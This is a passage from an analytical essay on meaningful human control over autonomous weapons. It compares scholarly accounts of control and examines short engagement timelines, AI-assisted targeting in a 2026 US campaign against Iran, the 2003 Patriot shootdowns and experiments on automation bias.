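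Sharkey is stricter here than Article 36 was in 2013, since an operator at level 3 does take a positive step to initiate the attack. But the line between levels 2 and 3 is hard to defend on psychological grounds. An operator with an hour to examine one proposed target may well deliberate more than an operator with seconds to choose from a list, and Sharkey himself warns that people tend to accept the top item on a ranked list. Time and information seem to matter more than the number of options.

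### Tracking and tracing

Suppose a commander releases an anti-armour weapon over a valley. For 30 minutes it will attack any vehicle whose heat and shape match its profile of a tank. Reconnaissance has found only enemy armour there, but after 12 minutes a convoy of civilian tractors drives in.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a way to analyse such a case, drawn from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help a stranger fails the first condition, because even a strong reason does not change what they do. A brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which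 people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, covers what the system would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does. A system that passes would detect children if they were at the target and would not report any if there were none. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background would fail. It labelled its photographs correctly, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

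If the commander means to spare civilians, a weapon whose sensor cannot tell tractors from tanks fails this test as soon as it is in use, even if no tractors come, because it would have attacked them if they had. It also fails if it spares tractors only by luck, perhaps because mud hides the heat of their engines. A better sensor might recognise tractors but still fail to recognise that a tank crew is trying to surrender. The commander could also change the surroundings instead of the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists, and soldiers could close the valley road for the same purpose.

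The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Similarly, a drunk driver may be incapable of responsible choice at the moment of a crash, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

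In the valley, the engineers may know that the sensor confuses tractors with tanks but regard its use as the army's responsibility. The commander may accept responsibility but believe that the weapon recognises only tanks. Each then has half of the necessary understanding, so nobody satisfies the tracing condition and there is a responsibility gap. Better training for the commander could close that gap.

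A commander who knows about the defect and releases the weapon anyway satisfies the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar unlawful attack and conclude that it also satisfies the tracking condition, because the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, however bad. Such an attack could be a war crime and still be under meaningful human control. They accept this result because, in their theory, control makes somebody responsible for an outcome without making the outcome right.

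This result depends on whose reasons count. They may be the commander's, but they may also be those of designers or legislators. If the law's reasons for protecting civilians count, the same attack fails the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that choosing whose reasons count is a moral decision, and that people must also set a threshold for how reliably a system has to respond to those reasons. Their account would help a weapons reviewer decide what to investigate, but it doesn't specify what result is good enough.

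### Control that varies with the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, define control by what the human being is there to do. They identify three functions:

- **Preventing failures.** In adversarial tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches. A person would catch such an error, even if the machine made fewer errors overall.
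- **Bearing responsibility.** A commander who could not foresee a bizarre error may lack the intent or knowledge needed for a criminal conviction. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not think payments by the state, a remedy close to Crootof's, can replace individual punishment.
- **Exercising moral agency.** Decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property must come from a moral agent.

The philosopher Susanne Burri disputes the last of these, arguing that an autonomous weapon, like a lion, shows no disrespect to those it kills. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that checking whether a target is legitimate is different from weighing the value of a life. This explains why a machine cannot perform this function, but a hurried operator may not perform it either.

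How much control these functions require depends on the weapon and its use. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules based on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works, including whether it loiters or learns. On their slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale, levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon, and states could agree on exceptions. A power of veto might be enough for a defensive system that attacks only objects, and approval of each target might be enough for attacks on crewed vehicles in a desert with no civilians. Level 5 would remain unacceptable unless the limits on area and time were so tight that the operator was really choosing the target.

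The valley weapon loiters where civilians may appear, so the default would apply and a person would have to choose each target. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope that the possibility of exceptions will win over governments that fear losing their defensive systems. But under a consensus rule, a single state could block an exception, which gives those governments a reason to reject the default.

### Control spread across an organisation

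Ekelhof (2018), in *Autonomous weapons: Operationalizing meaningful human control*, argues that the debate focuses too much on the operator. In her example, an F-16 pilot bombs a military compound at night, through cloud and heavy rain, using GPS-guided bombs. The pilot typically cannot see the target, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. This routine mission with a crewed aircraft looks much like Article 36's example of the "fire" button.

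People exercise this control before take-off, when intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander examine the target, and others estimate the civilian harm and recommend a weapon. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) traces this work through NATO's six-phase targeting process, drawing on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The alliance's political council approves broad sets of targets before the process begins. The joint force commander then turns political aims into military objectives, and staff develop a prioritised list of targets before anyone matches weapons to them. Ekelhof calls this "distributed control", and in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

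The F-16 case shows that one operator's ignorance does not prove a lack of control. It is less helpful for the valley example, because the F-16's bombs go to coordinates that people have already approved, whereas the anti-armour weapon selects vehicles that nobody has examined. Distributing control among many people can also leave each of them with only part of the necessary understanding, and the tracing condition then fails. Ekelhof herself warns that autonomous technology could either increase human control over targeting or cause an unacceptable loss of it.

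### Before the attack or during it

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe two opposing views on when humans must exercise control. Mark Roorda holds that NATO's targeting procedures can provide enough control even if nobody takes part in the engagement, because commanders who follow them will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons can behave as intended. Peter Asaro holds that a person must make a "near-time decision" to initiate each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require closeness in time or space. But they doubt that current procedures are enough, since a commander would have to assess, among other things, whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could deactivate the weapon in time.

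In the valley, the commander could meet Horowitz and Scharre's conditions at release with good grounds to expect no civilian traffic for half an hour. That would not meet Sharkey's conditions, because he requires someone to be able to react when the tractors appear. Article 36's position is less clear. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a co-author of Moyes wrote that his original arguments did not entail physical control over an autonomous weapon, but the 2016 papers also required the potential for timely intervention.

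McFarland suggests in *Minimum levels of human intervention* that IHL prescribes no particular degree of intervention, but that people must be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations they normally bear. One of those obligations is to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. An attacker can learn hardly anything that would trigger this duty during a shell's flight of a few seconds, but can learn a great deal during a 30-minute search. It is therefore unreasonable to require a power to abort for every projectile, as Horowitz and Scharre argued, but the requirement is much easier to defend for a weapon that keeps searching.

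### Dropping the loop, or the standard

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US Defense Department should stop asking whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop, because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. For example, the US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that will take direction from a pilot flying nearby. The pilot seems to be in the loop when giving an order, but it is less clear whether the pilot is still in it if an aircraft leaves its task to meet a sudden threat. Sharkey's scale has the same problem, since the valley weapon operates "without human involvement" only if the decision to release it does not count as involvement.

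DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would instead make meaningful human control the guiding standard for AI in targeting, exercised by various means during development and use. The recommendation is surprising because Washington prefers "judgment", but DiNapoli argues that the department already applies such a standard in a disjointed form. The proposal fits Ekelhof's point about distributed control, and it requires deciding when control at one stage can make up for its absence at another.

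The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* questions whether the concept is a distinct standard, because the law of armed conflict already requires commanders to obtain information about the area, the target and the weapon's effects, and a separate requirement would add nothing. This is a strong objection to Horowitz and Scharre's information condition, which uses lawfulness as its measure. It is weaker against a requirement that somebody be able to stop a weapon that is searching for targets, because existing law does not specify when that ability is necessary.

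## Whether control survives when engagements take seconds

People have time to stop a weapon that searches a valley for half an hour, but a missile attack on a ship may leave them only a few seconds, or none. Such engagements run at machine speed, which is too fast for a person to assess each target before the weapon must act.

### The seconds left for a person

The time left for a person to decide equals the detection distance divided by the threat's speed, minus the time the defensive system and its interceptor need. If a ship detects a missile 20 km away, flying at 700 metres per second, the missile will arrive in about 29 seconds. If the system and its interceptor need 20 of those seconds, the person has about 9.

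Modest changes to this invented case make a large difference:

| Change | Missile arrives in | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 seconds | 9 seconds |
| The ship detects the missile at 40 km | 57 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Detection and interception take 12 seconds | 29 seconds | 17 seconds |
| The missile flies at 1,000 metres per second | 20 seconds | None |

The operator has nine seconds to notice the alert, work out what it means and act. If four missiles arrive together, that leaves about two seconds for each. Nine seconds is a generous estimate because it allows for interception right at the ship's side. If the ship must destroy the missile 3 km out, the operator has about four seconds.

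The Russian-made Tor-M1 system can reportedly launch a missile eight seconds after identifying a target (Bode and Watts, *Meaning-less Human Control*, 2021). In January 2020 an Iranian crew used one to shoot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. By Iran's account, the operator tried to get authorisation but could not reach his superiors, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data.

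### A thousand targets in a day

A bridge or a headquarters does not move, so in principle a person has time to examine it before an attack. This becomes difficult when software proposes targets faster than staff can check them.

The most prominent recent example is the American war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In September, IANS, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that an AI chatbot had helped the US military identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One reviewer checking 1,000 targets in that time without a break would have about 86 seconds for each, while ten reviewers sharing the work would have about 14 minutes for each.

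The figure changed as news outlets repeated it. It began as a count of targets struck, which US military statements put at more than 1,000 on the first day (Defense One, 2026). The *Post* connected those strikes with the Maven Smart System, targeting software that includes Anthropic's chatbot Claude, in an article whose opening appears in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). But in a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian, two people told the newspaper that Maven had suggested "hundreds" of targets during planning for a possible attack. The Decoder wrote that Claude helped generate around 1,000 targets on the first day, and IANS later used similar wording.

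General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described "months and in some cases years" of planning against these targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. The time available for review was therefore not limited to the first 24 hours. The 86-second figure indicates the scale of the campaign but can't be used to determine how anyone reviewed a target.

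That scale still puts pressure on human judgment. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. An American corps using Maven needed twenty people to match the output of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*. If a hundredth of the staff produces the same output, each person is responsible for a hundred times as many targets. According to RTÉ, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions and that AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds, but he did not say in either remark how long people spent checking.

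On the first day, bombs hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a *New York Times* report that investigators had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish whether Maven proposed the target or whether a reviewer was short of time.

Commanders can also weaken a review even when time is not short. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets from the Lavender system in Gaza were probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept.

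### Two Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented failures of control at high speed involve Patriot, an American air defence system. In its automatic mode, Patriot fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist with more than 35 years' experience in Army air defence, traces this mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely.

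Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery detected it. The symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules of engagement allowed it, and they fired, killing both airmen.

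The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have, so a descending Tornado could fit them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, and it had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Army had trained the battery's crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A minute was enough time for a useful decision, but the battery's crew had too little information and the wrong training to make one.

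Commanders then wanted a "second look" before any launch, so they had units keep their launchers on standby while Patriot stayed in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor detected a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot. A person had taken the positive step that Article 36 would ask for in 2013, without realising that it would start an attack.

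An Army board recommended reprimanding the director, who had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft.

Bode and Watts place these cases within a study of 28 air defence systems. They conclude that operators often keep the final decision formally but lack the time, the knowledge of the system and the awareness of the situation to make it properly. They examined in detail only incidents that ended in disaster, so their study cannot establish how often this happens, but it does show that having a person at the controls does not guarantee control. Trusting people more is not always the remedy either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* disregarded correct information from their ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

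### Experiments on automation bias

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers accept bad advice from a machine. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether its source was well tested or still in testing.

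The civilian comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 experiment by Horowitz and Kahn with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could check the answer, the civilians switched to a wrong answer in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

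This is encouraging, but the study does not isolate the effect of military training. The two surveys were three years apart, the cadets knew more about AI, and they got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. The cadets also faced no danger and did not have to wait for hours. Both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, although some participants may have been confident in their first answer.

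The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the source as well tested. That is sensible if the description is accurate, but the Patriot crews had also learned to trust their system, and their trust was misplaced. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. Operators may therefore be less alert when they supervise a more reliable weapon.

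Outside the military, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The participants in those four were all experts doing tasks from their own field. Expertise probably helps people avoid automation bias, provided they have time to use it.

### Setting limits before the attack

If nobody can judge each target in time, people can decide beforehand what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. *Limits of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin et al., 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, combines such limits with human supervision and control of the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. A cap on the number of engagements, which was dropped from the UN text in September, serves the same purpose.

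Moyes made a similar case for missile defence in the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He told the peers that a system watching an area of sky and responding to a programmed radar signature was "effectively controlled". This view is closer to Article 36's 2016 position on the fastest systems than to its 2013 demand for a fresh human judgment whenever a new attack needs one.

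After the commander switches the system on, an airliner may stray off course or a friendly aircraft's identification equipment may fail. Bode and Watts object that air defence systems already operate within limits of this kind and still shoot down the wrong aircraft. A defender of limits can reply that those in Kuwait were badly drawn, since the British inquiry called for criteria based on the Iraqi threat. But a narrower target profile also makes the system more likely to miss a real missile that flies a little slower or at an unexpected angle. A cap on engagements has a similar drawback, because a large attack could exhaust it while missiles are still arriving. Commanders have to choose in advance between the risk of hitting the wrong aircraft and the risk of letting a missile through. That choice is a substantial human judgment, even though it concerns no particular target.

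### Keeping a supervisor with a veto

A supervisor decides only whether to interrupt. Once the interceptor is close to its target, hardly anything that person learns can make a difference.

Hawley doubts that people can do this job reliably. An American general described it to him as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Operators who rarely control the system by hand lose the skills they need to take over. US law has required an "affirmative human decision" for ballistic missile defences since 1987, but in Hawley's experience people treated a "warm body" at the control station as enough.

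Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues for keeping the human operator, who slows an interception and makes it more likely to fail but also prevents wrongful shootdowns. The Tornado inquiry supports this, since a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. After 2003 the Army taught crews to question Patriot's classifications and added oversight of its engagements. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

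A veto is therefore worth having when the operator has a minute to decide, independent information and permission to doubt the machine, but it adds little when the operator has nine seconds and only one screen to go on.

### Certifying the weapon

The engineer Mary Cummings, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification." People would decide before deployment whether testing had shown that a weapon performs at least as well as humans do. Operators would then not have to approve individual attacks, a task they do badly.

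After certification, the enemy may change tactics, engineers may update the software, or commanders may use the weapon somewhere new. Patriot's automatic mode had that last problem, because the Army took logic suited to Safeguard's mission and used it in crowded airspace. Testers also cannot try every combination of circumstances. Even if testing resembles combat, 300 test engagements without an error would be compatible with an error rate of about 1%.

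Supporters can answer that a certificate could cover only specified conditions and expire when the software changes. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) strengthens their case by tracing the Patriot accidents to decisions that procurement officials and contractors made during software development. But the same history shows a weakness in the institutions that would certify weapons. Testing helps only if someone has the authority to keep a faulty weapon out of service. Patriot had trouble telling friend from foe in many training exercises, and Defense Department reviewers were puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

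Certification also cannot determine whether a future attack will be proportionate. A test can measure how often a weapon recognises a missile, but proportionality depends on the circumstances of the attack, which do not yet exist when the weapon is tested. This matters less for an interceptor over open sea than for a weapon that attacks vehicles in a town.

### Slowing weapons down, or allowing speed only in defence

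Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, proposes that designers slow autonomous weapons enough for people to reason and apply the law while the weapons operate. This rule leaves people far more of the decision than the others do, and lets them respond to changes. An obvious objection is that enemies would not slow their missiles. Saxon expects states to keep building faster weapons because none wants to fall behind.

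An exception for defence against objects would meet much of that objection. Sharkey, who in 2018 rejected even a veto as a general form of control, told the Lords committee in 2023 that he accepted systems that sense and react to military objects, such as Phalanx. He gave the example of MANTIS, a German gun that shoots down mortar shells and, according to its manufacturer, can also work out where they came from. He accepted the interception but not automatic return fire at the launch site, which might be in the middle of a village. Moyes would also prohibit systems that target people.

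Under this exception, a human still decides when and where to switch on the defence. The exception does not prevent misidentification, since in both Patriot shootdowns an aircraft was mistaken for a missile. The argument for it is that shooting down a real missile usually kills nobody, so the fastest decisions are confined to cases where a correct engagement does little harm. The exception still needs limits on where the system operates, to keep it away from crewed aircraft.

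### What insisting on control could cost

Hawley supports highly automated defence against a saturation attack, in which too many ballistic missiles arrive at once for human operators to handle. After the F-18 shootdown, Patriot units could fire only with the Air Force's specific permission, which often takes longer to get than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile. In Hawley's words, this "took Patriot out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came, but if they had, troops that Patriot was there to protect might have died because of the safeguard.

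Speed can also help an attacker win battles. One of the *Post*'s sources said that Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to strike back by speeding up the campaign. A slow review can also lead to deaths, because enemy launchers can still fire until they are destroyed.

But an attacker in a planned campaign has more control over the pace than a defender facing an incoming missile. The missile limits the defender's time, although a radar placed further forward or a working data link can give the defender more, as the arithmetic and the Tornado inquiry both suggest. The attacker largely chooses how many targets to strike on the first day and how many people will check them. A mobile launcher about to fire may justify a hurried decision, but a headquarters that has been on the target list for months does not. Reviewers can take the time they need over the headquarters if their commanders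 accept fewer strikes or provide more staff.
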